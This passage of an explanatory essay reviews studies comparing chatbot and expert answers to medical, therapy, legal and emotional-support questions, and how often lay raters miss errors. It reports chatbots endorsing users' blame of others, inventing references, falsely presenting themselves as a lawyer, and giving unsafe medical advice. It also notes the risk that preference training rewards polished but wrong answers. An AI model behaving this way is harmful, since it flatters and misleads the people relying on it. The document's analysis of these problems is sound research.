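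Developers can produce some of this warmth by asking the chatbot for it. Guo and colleagues instructed theirs to be empathetic and nonjudgmental, and a diabetologist commented on the tone of its early drafts. The human clinicians received no such instructions or feedback. The chatbot's largest lead was in empathy, at 1.06 points, about twice its lead in clinical accuracy.

The chatbot's higher accuracy ratings could partly reflect the tone of its answers. The raters barely agreed about which answers were accurate, with a reliability of 0.09 for a single rating. They also flagged safety concerns almost equally often, in 43 of 432 ratings of the chatbot's answers and 45 of 432 ratings of the clinicians'. If the chatbot's answers had been clearly more accurate, raters might have flagged them less often. But an answer can be inaccurate without being unsafe, so this is only weak evidence.

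The raters also correctly identified the source in 81% of their ratings. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the length and style of the chatbot's answers may have influenced the clinicians' opinions despite the blinding.

None of these comparisons tested style alone by showing raters polished and plain versions of the same answer, or length alone by adding sentences that contain no new information.

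### The likeliest explanation in each study

In the Reddit study, the best explanation for the preference is that the physicians left things out. ChatGPT's lead was much smaller against the longest physician replies, and in the printed exchanges it gave instructions and reassurance that the physicians omitted. Longer answers made room for this material, but we can't tell from the study whether length alone would have helped. Warmth probably contributed too, as in the exchange about the metal bar, where raters preferred ChatGPT's answer even though it scored lower for information.

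Clear writing is the most likely explanation for the preference in the HealthTap comparison. The model's answers were about as long as the doctors', and blinded physicians did not find them more complete. Ease of understanding was the only quality on which both the high-accuracy and lower-accuracy model answers clearly beat the doctors'. The high-accuracy answers did even better, perhaps because they were accurate or because the questions were easier.

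Length is again a poor explanation for the preference in the diabetes study. The chatbot's largest leads were in empathy and clear next steps, which suggests that both style and useful content contributed. The study can't show how much each contributed, because the chatbot had instructions about tone and the raters could usually recognize its answers.

The Stack Overflow programmers mostly chose the human answers. When they did choose ChatGPT's answer, style is a more likely reason than length or completeness, because its answers had little advantage in either.

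## How often raters miss errors, and whether expertise or checking helps

Raters can give a wrong answer high marks because they don't notice the error or because they underestimate how serious it is. They may also know that the error matters and still prefer the answer because the rest of it is clearer, kinder or more complete. Raters who miss errors need more knowledge or a way to check, but those who prefer the answer despite the error may be choosing sensibly if the error is small and the alternative is curt or useless.

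Few studies can distinguish between these three reasons. The Reddit clinicians' high marks for the toothpick answer are consistent with all of them. The lay raters on HealthTap judged whether each answer was valid, which can reveal errors they missed but not errors they noticed and underrated. Some of the low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than clearly wrong, so the share that raters called valid is not the rate at which they missed errors.

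The Stack Overflow study can better separate the reasons for choosing a wrong answer. The programmers judged correctness before choosing, and they accepted 39% of the wrong answers as correct. Interviews also revealed errors that they had noticed but underestimated. Comparing each programmer's correctness ratings with their choices could also show how often they preferred an answer they knew was wrong.

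Having raters mark the errors is a more exact method. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) had people with degrees in seven fields highlight the faulty phrases and sentences in long answers and explain what was wrong, because an overall preference doesn't reveal particular errors. If lay raters marked the same answers, comparing the marks would show which errors only the specialists had noticed.

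### What lay raters missed in emotional support

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, did compare lay raters with trained ones on the same answers, and they recorded whether raters noticed something separately from how strong they thought it was. Their subject was emotional support, where answers are seldom right or wrong in the way that code is. Instead of errors, the raters looked for nine behaviors, which fall into three groups:

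- soothing, such as naming the person's feelings as understandable
- reframing, such as suggesting another explanation for what happened
- endorsing, which means agreeing with the person's theory about other people's motives or with their verdict on who is to blame, or raising the emotional temperature

Suppose someone writes that a friend didn't reply to a message. Calling their hurt understandable is soothing, but telling them "They clearly don't respect you" is endorsing, because it presents a guess about the friend as a fact. An answer can do both in the same warm tone.

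GPT-5.6 answered each of 30 Reddit posts three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Because the model wrote all 90 answers, the study can't show how lay raters would have compared them with a human expert's. Each of 94 American adults read one post and its three answers, then marked whether each behavior was present and, if so, how strong it was. Two clinically trained raters independently coded 60 of the answers in the same way.

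Chi and colleagues report the lay raters' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often the raters detected a behavior when it was present, and specificity is how often they correctly said it was absent when it was not there. Both measures are needed because a rater who marks every behavior as present has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. A behavior counts as present if both trained raters marked it, and the lay verdict is the majority vote of about three people.

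| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Marked present when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% | 20% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% | 14% |

Lay raters missed 12 of the 30 cases of endorsing, or 40%. This is almost the same as the Stack Overflow miss rate, but the tasks are so different that the match is probably a coincidence. With 30 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 25% to 58%.

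Chi and colleagues conclude that lay raters have a particular blind spot for endorsing. The table only partly supports this. Lay raters marked endorsing 60% of the time when it was present and 14% of the time when it was absent, a difference of 46 points, compared with 45 for soothing and 47 for reframing. By this measure, they distinguished presence from absence about equally well for all three groups of behaviors, but they marked soothing as present much more readily. Perhaps a kind tone was enough for them to see comfort and made them slow to notice anything else.

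Other evidence also suggests that endorsing is hard to judge. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another about it, with a reliability of 0.08, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing. Trained raters found it hard too. Their agreement was only 0.40 for endorsing, compared with 0.80 for soothing, so the ratings that lay raters failed to match are not very reliable themselves.

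The study provides less evidence about the other two reasons for high marks. Raters scored how strong each behavior was, but the published results don't include a separate figure for how often lay raters noticed endorsing but underrated its strength.

The raters also scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the friend's answers averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. The researchers had decided in advance to count a gap of less than half a point as equivalent, and the result passed that equivalence test. The HealthTap comparison had no such test. Across nearly 9,000 answers, the friend's contained more endorsing than the therapist's, and the overall ratings did not reflect this difference. The difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations, however, so the helpfulness scores might have moved very little even if every rater had noticed the endorsing and disliked it.

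Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it can be right to agree with someone who has been treated unfairly. A rater may notice the agreement, think it is deserved, and find the answer helpful for that reason.

### Advice that matches expectations

Patients can also prefer inaccurate advice because it is what they expect from a doctor. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in Bangalore, at a large campus whose staff ranged from researchers to drivers and kitchen workers. They showed 100 adults pairs of scripted conversations in which two chatbots dealt with a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots reached the same correct diagnosis in each case. The accurate one followed clinical guidelines, such as by recommending rest, fluids and paracetamol for a high fever. The acceptable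 one recommended antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrheal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache, all of which are common treatments in India but go against the guidelines.

In this first phase, 54% of participants chose the acceptable chatbot in at least two of the three cases. This majority was not statistically significant, but preferences differed by education. Among people with a university degree, 64% preferred the accurate chatbot, compared with 28% of those who had left education by the end of grade 12.

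The researchers asked participants for their reasons but did not ask them to look for errors. Many participants didn't count rest as treatment, and one said, "Action is better than doing nothing." Another believed that antibiotics help even against a virus. Only two of the 100 preferred the accurate chatbot because antibiotics are inappropriate for viral infections, so most people who chose the antibiotics probably saw no error in them. However, at least one participant recognized zinc as a known treatment for diarrhea but still preferred the chatbot that gave the acceptable advice, because it seemed smarter.

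Some participants described the acceptable chatbot as more empathetic or more human, although the conversations were equivalent apart from the treatment. The researchers had also swapped the small differences in wording between the two chatbots, so these can't explain the impression. People who liked the advice seem to have credited the chatbot with a better manner, whereas researchers usually assume the reverse, that style influences trust. This is another reason to be cautious about the Stack Overflow programmers' accounts of what convinced them.

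In the second phase, another 100 people compared the acceptable chatbot with a new version of the accurate one that added a sentence or two of explanation to the same advice. For the cold, it explained that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and that its own treatment was preferable. This time 85% preferred the accurate chatbot. The share who chose the acceptable one in all three cases fell from 23% to 2%. Education still made a difference, but with the explanation, people in both education groups were more likely to prefer the accurate chatbot.

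Encouragingly, a short explanation changed many choices. However, Raghunath and colleagues added one only to the accurate advice, so they can't tell whether people responded to the explanation's truth or just to being given a reason. One participant valued the explanation partly because it showed that the chatbot "is educated". A false but fluent explanation for the antibiotics might also have persuaded people, as in the Columbia research on AI diagnoses.

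### Who notices errors, and what sways them

In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on familiar topics. One judged answers by whether the wording sounded odd, which would not catch an error in fluent prose. But the small Stack Overflow study found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors.

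Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, gave two groups of people answers with planted errors. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, while others had minor errors (such as a made-up name), major errors or bad grammar. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a cure for stress.

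The first group was 377 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The second was 20 "experts", who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but no special knowledge of the topics. Both groups saw two answers at a time and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side will win. With a gap of 100 points, it should win about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

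| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Master's graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Based on these ratings, crowdworkers would choose a long answer with several major errors over a short correct one about 58% of the time, and the graduates would do so about 31% of the time. If both answers were long, crowdworkers would choose the correct one over the one with major errors 59% of the time, and the graduates 83%.

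Wu and Aji then repeated the comparison with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. This helps to distinguish people who miss an error from people who notice it but prefer the answer anyway, since the second group can mark the answer down for accuracy and still call it helpful. The crowdworkers rated short answers with several major errors (955) almost as accurate as short correct ones (963), so they had mostly either not noticed the errors or not looked for them.

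Length also influenced the graduates. They rated a long answer with one minor error well above a short correct answer, although that may be a fair judgment if the error is only a wrong name. They judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so the gaps between their ratings are uncertain. They may have done better than the crowdworkers because they tried harder. They spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowdworkers only had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice.

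Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 specialists with degrees and work experience in fields such as biology, law and history to compare popular human answers from Reddit with answers from the version of GPT-3 used on HealthTap. On average across the fields, the specialists preferred GPT-3's answer 62% of the time. They preferred it 90% of the time in economics and law, but only 24% of the time in history. The human answers in history were by far the longest, averaging 356 words, so the historians may have been responding to length or detail as well as to accuracy.

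Xu and colleagues also compared the specialists' written reasons with those of crowdworkers who had rated answers from WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of 50 reasons, and the crowdworkers in 20 of 50. Completeness was the deciding factor for specialists 12 times and for crowdworkers 6 times. Crowdworkers more often chose an answer for being concise or specific. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. But the two groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any given factor.

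One specialist noticed that an answer wrongly credited blood thinners with breaking up clots, an error most lay raters would probably miss. Another specialist, comparing answers about why people go bald on top but not at the sides, preferred GPT-3's because it gave two causes (hormones, and environmental factors such as sun exposure) while the human answer gave only one theory. The same specialist wrote that baldness is due to genes, which neither answer mentioned, so the longer list of causes seems to have impressed them even though they knew it left out the main one.

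Such comparisons are harder with newer models, which make fewer obvious errors. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same 90 medical answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The physicians clearly distinguished the models, rating ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and least harmful, while the laypeople rated all three about equally. But the groups may have disagreed less than this suggests, because the laypeople rated trust, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice, not accuracy or harm. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for each model, so there were almost none for the laypeople to miss.

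*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) also asked its two groups of raters different questions. It tested chatbots' advice for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Researchers with training in the field found 86% of the answers inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. For example, the chatbots recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to people whose phones probably already contained spyware. Then 114 survivors of such abuse rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be. Their ratings of the flawed answers did not differ significantly from their ratings of the others.

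This is a weak test, because only 22 answers were flawless and nobody asked the survivors about accuracy. Even so, it is worrying that survivors felt more confident following advice from Aimee, a chatbot made for victims of partner abuse, than from any other chatbot. Aimee had the highest share of unsafe answers (74%).

The survivors' comments show that they did notice some dangers. The researchers often marked answers as unsafe for not warning that a change, such as a new phone plan, might provoke the abuser. Survivors raised the same fear 72 times. One pointed out that getting a separate plan could start an argument with the spouse who paid the bills. The survivors had no technical training, but they knew the situation from experience, and ratings of confidence or difficulty recorded this knowledge poorly.

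Professional knowledge doesn't always reverse the preference for chatbots, either. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that therapists, like general users, rated chatbot answers above those of other therapists. On HealthTap, physicians who graded blind gave chatbot and human answers about the same scores for accuracy. We don't know that the professionals overlooked anything in either case, because the chatbot's answers may have been good. The evidence that experts notice more errors is stronger than the evidence that they dislike chatbot answers.

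### Time and tools for checking

To test whether checking helps, a study could give people the same wrong answers but vary how much time they have and whether they can use a search engine or run the code. None of these studies did this. Comparing different studies is a poor substitute because their raters and questions also differ.

Still, the comparisons suggest that access to tools is not enough. The Stack Overflow programmers had such tools but spent only about four minutes on each pair, mostly reading. The WebGPT crowdworkers could check answers against documents. Xu and colleagues point out that this let them confirm individual statements but covered only part of each answer, and that people without training may misjudge whether a document is relevant. A document also can't easily show what an answer has left out.

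Thorough checking takes much longer. Xu and colleagues' specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question. The researchers who graded the advice on abuse first agreed on two to four trustworthy sources for each answer, then compared the answer with them. The two graders tested their agreement on 30 answers, but both considered all 30 completely accurate, so the test couldn't show whether they would agree about an inaccurate one.

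Few people will spend half an hour checking a chatbot's answer to an everyday question. The short explanations in Bangalore were more practical, but they came from the chatbot itself, so a reader would have to trust that they were true.

A second language model could also check the answer. In the emotional-support study, two models that had not written the answers agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average scores (0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for the lay raters' averages). But when Wu and Aji used GPT-4 as a judge, it sometimes rated a long answer with several major errors above a short correct one, even though its written justification identified errors. Newer models may be better judges, but neither study tested whether lay raters miss fewer errors when they can see a model's verdict.

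## The case that the comparisons were unfair: stronger experts, other fields and newer models

The physicians on r/AskDocs were unpaid volunteers writing short replies to strangers. They could not examine them or see their medical records. If raters prefer a full, tidy answer to a quick note, we learn little about how a chatbot compares with an expert who is trying to give the best possible answer, or with a doctor who knows the patient.

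The chatbots were also weaker than today's, so the best-known results may underrate both experts and chatbots. The chatbot's lead in the ratings should shrink with better experts and grow with better models, or at least become more deserved.

One reply is that a quick note is often what people get. The comparison that Ayers and colleagues made suits someone choosing between posting on Reddit and asking a chatbot, but someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot over their own doctor needs a different one.

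### Forum replies as a benchmark

Physicians' forum replies do seem easy to beat. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated answers to Reddit health questions on ten criteria, including empathy, references and recognition of uncertainty. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings for physicians' replies were negative. Gemini 2.5 Pro received more than 90% positive ratings on nine criteria, and GPT-5 did so on seven.

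The review of empathy studies by Howcroft and colleagues allows a rough test of how much the forums matter. It combined the results of 13 studies, five of which took their questions from public forums. The other eight mostly used emails and messages from medical records. In a simple average of the published results, the chatbot's lead in empathy was 1.3 standard deviations in the forum studies and about half that, 0.6, in the others. The forums may not be responsible for the whole gap, because the studies also differed in their raters, models and medical specialties.

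The results varied so much that the overall average of 0.87 describes few of the settings well. Howcroft and colleagues report an I² of 97%, meaning nearly all the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. At one extreme, GPT-4 led hospital staff by 2.08 standard deviations in replies to patients' complaints. At the other, dermatologists led GPT-3.5 by 0.99, so a dermatologist's answer would seem more empathetic about three times out of four.

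That dermatology study, by Reynolds and colleagues, is one of only two in the review in which clinicians answered their own patients and could see their records. Physician raters found the dermatologists' replies significantly more empathetic than the chatbot's. Other raters also found them more empathetic, but the difference was not significant. In the other study, on messages to an internal medicine practice, GPT-4 led by 0.48. Two studies are weak evidence, but both results are worse for the chatbot than the average, as we would expect if the objection were right.

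The second dermatology study in which humans did better is harder to interpret because its researchers counted empathetic phrases instead of asking for ratings, and nobody had told the chatbot, a medical model called Med-PaLM 2, to be empathetic. Howcroft and colleagues reviewed only empathy, and they warn that inaccurate advice could cancel out any benefit from a kinder tone. They also rated the risk of bias as serious in six of the 15 studies and moderate in the rest.

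### Therapists

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compared therapists' answers with those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. The researchers took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public website where licensed therapists answer questions about problems such as depression and relationships. They paired one therapist's answer to each question with one chatbot's. Then 150 American adults and 23 licensed therapists rated the answers without being told that any came from a chatbot.

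The adults rated the chatbots' answers higher on all five qualities in the survey, including clarity, support and whether the response answered the question. The therapists agreed, and they also rated the chatbots' answers more acceptable from a professional perspective. There were only 23 therapists, however, and many of their results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

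The chatbots used more hedging phrases, such as "it depends", than the therapists did, so a confident tone does not explain this preference. In the Stack Overflow comparison, ChatGPT had sounded more certain than the human experts. The chatbots' answers were also longer and more positive than the therapists', and harder to read according to a readability formula.

Despite their ratings, about three-quarters of the adults said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and none strongly preferred a chatbot. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend a chatbot for general information, but 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. People may reasonably like a chatbot's written answer and still want someone who will remember them next week and is accountable for the advice.

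The researchers screened the answers for harm before showing them, but did not check their accuracy. The objection about weak benchmarks also applies to this study, because the therapists had written their answers for a public message board.

*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to testing experts at their best. The researchers recruited 13 professionals, mostly psychologists, and told them that their answers would compete with ChatGPT's. Each expert had a month to respond to nine of 18 short scenes from couple therapy, with no limit on length. The experts then voted on one another's answers, and only the winning answer to each scene was used in the comparison. The researchers also chose the best of several answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4.

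A sample of 830 American adults rated the answers. For each scene, they saw either the therapist's answer or ChatGPT's and scored it from 1 to 7 on five statements, such as that it was caring or that a good therapist would say it. ChatGPT's answers averaged 27.7 out of 35 and the therapists' averaged 26.1. The difference is about a third of a point per statement, though Hatch and colleagues call it large.

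The participants also guessed who had written each answer. They were right only slightly more often than chance, but their guesses went with much larger differences in the scores:

| Average score out of 35 | Guessed "therapist" | Guessed "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | 29.97 | 25.50 |
| Therapists' answers | 28.80 | 22.74 |

ChatGPT's answers scored higher in both columns. The gap between the columns could mean that people marked an answer down if they thought a chatbot had written it, or that people who disliked an answer concluded that no therapist would have written it. The researchers did not assign beliefs about who wrote each answer, so the table can't show which explanation is right.

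This contest was also uneven. ChatGPT's prompt included long definitions of the qualities to be rated and an instruction to optimize them, and its answers were almost twice as long as the therapists'. Four of the 13 experts had no background in couple therapy. A single written reply also leaves out most of what a therapist does, such as asking questions and listening to each partner's answers. Nobody checked the replies for accuracy, which would be difficult to define when the couple is imaginary. Still, these experts knew about the contest and had plenty of time, and the raters scored their replies slightly lower.

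### Lawyers

Legal advice is easier to check than therapy, at least in principle, because it makes claims about what the law allows. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CHI 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, tested how willing lay people were to act on legal advice. Three British lawyers, specializing in traffic, planning and property law, each advised on six cases in their own field. They were unpaid, and one co-wrote the paper, but they wrote their advice specifically for the study and often took days or weeks. GPT-4o advised on the same 18 cases.

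In the first experiment, 100 people living in the UK rated from 1 to 9 whether they would feel confident acting on each piece of advice. The half who were not told the source gave GPT-4o's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw a true source label, and for them the difference was not significant (7.42 against 7.30). A second experiment, with 78 new participants and no labels, found a smaller gap in the same direction (7.08 against 6.82).

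The lawyers' answers were longer than GPT-4o's, averaging 170 words to 124, so length can't be the reason. GPT-4o's answers were harder to read by a standard formula, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality.

Another possible reason is a flaw in the materials. Three of GPT-4o's 18 answers opened with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". The researchers removed these words for a third experiment, in which people had to guess the source, but left them in for the two that measured willingness to act. Some participants in those two experiments may therefore have read a false claim that a lawyer was speaking. This affected only three answers, so it may not explain the whole difference.

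Schneiders and colleagues did not evaluate the accuracy of the advice. In one of their examples, a council had refused permission for a colored metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited sections of two planning laws and advised the person to comply. The planning lawyer wrote that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its color or material unless the property is listed or lies in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build.

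In another case, a man had received a notice under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated that name and described the offense of obstructing the road. The traffic lawyer worked out which Act the notice probably referred to and explained a different offense. Participants spent about 45 seconds on each case, so few could have looked up either law.

### Doctors answering their own patients

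*Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* is the largest comparison with doctors' everyday work. Seventeen oncologists in China supplied 4,257 records of real written consultations with new and existing patients, and GPT-4 answered the same messages in a simulation. The researchers separated requests for explanations, such as what a scan showed, from requests for help with treatment decisions.

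This study did check accuracy separately. A panel of three other oncologists judged accuracy and safety, while 20 cancer patients rated trustworthiness and empathy. The table gives the share of answers that met each description:

| | Explanations: oncologists | Explanations: GPT-4 | Decisions: oncologists | Decisions: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate (oncologist panel) | 95.1% | 92.4% | 98.0% | 96.9% |
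| Potentially harmful (oncologist panel) | 3.6% | 4.9% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| At least moderately trustworthy (patients) | 77.5% | 77.6% | 93.3% | 50.7% |
| Empathy "great" or "excellent" (patients) | 61.6% | 56.8% | 70.3% | 16.9% |

The patients trusted the two sources equally for explanations but trusted the oncologists far more for treatment decisions. They also found the oncologists more empathetic, whereas the oncologists on the panel rated GPT-4 as more empathetic for both kinds of request. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about most studies in the empathy review, because their raters were not patients and had not asked the questions.

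The oncologists were slightly more accurate on both kinds of request. The paper reports this difference as significant for decisions (p < 0.001) but not for explanations (p = 0.39). Running the chi-square test it names on its published counts gives roughly the reverse, with p-values of about 0.001 for explanations and 0.1 for decisions. As far as accuracy goes, this makes it doubtful that GPT-4 matched the oncologists on explanations but fell behind on decisions, as the paper concludes.

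The patients' trust did not track accuracy closely either. For decisions, trust differed by 43 percentage points while accuracy differed by about one. One possible reason is that GPT-4 received only the patients' side of each conversation. If the doctor had asked a question, GPT-4 received only the answer, so its reply may have seemed to miss the point. The doctors had the whole exchange, and some of them already knew the patient.

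Patients and doctors can also disagree about accuracy. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's as slightly more accurate. News stories attributed a similar pattern to the HealthTap study. But neither group found a significant difference in overall quality, and the patients thought the doctors' answers showed more empathy.

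In *ChatGPT vs. neurologists*, a group of neurologists and ChatGPT each answered four common questions about multiple sclerosis, and 1,133 people with the disease rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. ChatGPT scored higher for empathy, but only by 1.4 points on a scale from 10 to 50, and satisfaction did not differ significantly. College graduates were less likely than people with a high school education to prefer ChatGPT's answers. The ratings covered preference, satisfaction and empathy, not accuracy.

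The first half of the objection is therefore partly right, since chatbots have a smaller lead, or none, in several comparisons with experts who made more effort or knew the patient. But weak forum replies can't explain the whole preference, because raters also favored chatbots over therapists and lawyers who wrote for a study, and over the British diabetes clinicians. We know much less about whether raters were right to prefer the chatbots, because the therapy and law studies did not check accuracy.

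### Unsafe answers to 222 questions

The second half of the objection is that the chatbots were obsolete. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots from late 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The researchers asked each chatbot 222 short questions, such as "How do you treat white patches?" The questions came from common internet searches and covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health. Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers, one physician per answer.

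The physicians marked an answer as problematic if it fell below the standard of a written answer from a board-certified specialist. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. They also marked 5.0% of Claude's answers, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe, meaning that an answer could harm someone who acted on it.

Some of the unsafe answers were plainly dangerous. GPT-4o suggested gently shaking a child's head to remove playdough from the ear. Gemini wrote that a mother with herpes could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, but this could give the baby a fatal infection. Several chatbots recommended giving babies water without warning that it can kill a young infant.

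The most common problem was that the chatbots didn't ask for information they needed. They nearly always answered at once, while a doctor would first have asked a child's age or how far along a pregnancy was. All four gave problematic answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the likely causes depend on the stage.

The physicians may have been strict. They marked down GPT-4o's advice about a child who had swallowed a penny because it didn't ask whether the object might have been something else, such as a button battery. That criticism is medically sound, but many of the short human replies on Reddit would lose marks for the same reason. The physicians also knew that all the answers came from chatbots, though not which ones, and physicians in the HealthTap study graded a model's answers lower when they knew the source.

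The study included no human answers, so it can't show whether the chatbots were less safe than doctors. Draelos and colleagues believe that doctors who know the patient give unsafe advice in far fewer than 5% of cases, but they had no data on this. In the Chinese cancer study, the panel thought 3.6% of the oncologists' explanations and 1.5% of their replies about decisions could cause harm. The questions in that study were different and the patients supplied much more information, so the figures are only a rough guide.

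### How accurate are current models?

The most direct evidence of improvement comes from asking older and newer models the same questions. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put 61 questions to ChatGPT-4o in 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna in 2026. The share of fully accurate answers rose from 86.9% to 93.4%. Four of the eight inaccurate answers became fully accurate, and no accurate answer got worse. With so few questions, the improvement was not statistically significant.

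Chatbots do much worse on harder tasks. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used 238 real consultations in which patients asked follow-up questions, and had a language model score the chatbots' answers against those of verified physicians. It marked 41.2% of GPT-5's answers correct, 47.5% partially correct and 11.3% wrong. The older GPT-4o had 18.6% correct and 11.7% wrong, so by this measure the newer model gave more complete answers but made about as many outright errors.

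The weak-benchmark problem also affects *ThReadMed-QA*, which treats the physicians' answers as correct by definition, so a chatbot can lose marks for contradicting a physician who was mistaken. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386. Comparison with short replies may have made the chatbot look better in the Reddit study, but a test like this one may penalize it for differing from them.

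Measured safety also depends heavily on the task. In *DischargeBench* (2026), models explained hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, and GPT-5.5 gave unsafe advice in about one in 10,000 claims. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a set of simulated emergency medicine tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one critical safety requirement in 27.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. The first rate is per claim and the other two are per trial, so they can't be compared directly. But explaining instructions that a hospital has already written is easier than managing an emergency.

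We have no comparable 2026 figure for programming questions. The error rate that Kabir and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 is probably far too high for current models, but someone would have to check a new set of answers as carefully to find out by how much.

Current chatbots are probably more accurate than experts on some tasks, but these results don't establish that they are more accurate in general. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 equaled or outperformed senior trainees on an orthopedic surgery exam. However, exam questions supply the relevant facts, which patients often leave out.

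### When the chatbot is usually right

If a chatbot is usually more accurate than an expert, preferring it is reasonable even for someone who can't judge the content. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions and an expert on 10%, and their errors are unrelated. Only one of them will be right on 14% of questions, and in about two-thirds of those cases it will be the chatbot (9.5% of all questions, against 4.5% for the expert). Someone who studies both answers will do better than someone who always follows the chatbot only if they can pick the right answer more than 68% of the time in those cases.

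On these assumptions, a study would find that raters preferred the chatbot and that this preference usually served them well. It would not show that they could recognize accuracy. To test that, researchers would have to look separately at the 4.5% of questions that only the expert got right, because someone who always follows the chatbot gets all of these wrong.

An average can also hide questions on which it is a bad idea to follow the chatbot. The chatbot may be more accurate than a hurried doctor at explaining a test result but less accurate about a treatment that depends on the patient's history. A person who trusts the chatbot after many good explanations may not notice when they have moved to the second kind of question.

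The errors that remain may be harder to spot, because developers can find and correct the obvious ones more easily. In the testicular cancer study, four answers were still inaccurate in 2026. All four were partially accurate but clinically misleading, and three had improved since 2024. A reader who checks one or two statements in such an answer may find them correct and trust the rest.

References can give the same false reassurance. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* found that GPT-5 had invented or misrepresented a third of its references, including some that accompanied correct answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, ChatGPT-5.2 invented between 18% and 50% of its references. A real article that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch than an invented one, because the reader has to understand the article as well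 as look it up.

Other errors can't be spotted from the text alone because they depend on the reader's situation. Advice to give a constipated child more water is sound for a six-year-old but dangerous for a newborn. A parent who doesn't know that age matters has no reason to question the advice, however carefully they read it.

Even so, errors that are harder to notice don't necessarily lead people to accept more wrong answers. The Stack Overflow study found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, and its programmers missed 39% of the wrong answers they rated. Together, those rates would mean that about 20 of every 100 answers were both wrong and accepted. At the error rate in the 2026 testicular cancer test, a reader who noticed no errors would accept about seven wrong answers in every 100. The two fields are too different for a real comparison, but the arithmetic shows that a large fall in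 errors can outweigh a rise in the miss rate. None of these studies has measured how often lay raters miss a current model's errors, so we don't know whether the miss rate has risen, or by how much.

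## What happens when a model is trained on such ratings

Companies that build chatbots also ask people which of two answers is better, and they use the choices for preference training. If a rater overlooks an error in a well-written answer and chooses that answer, the next version of the model may produce more answers like it.

### From choices to a training signal

Preference training usually has three steps. People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers to questions. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

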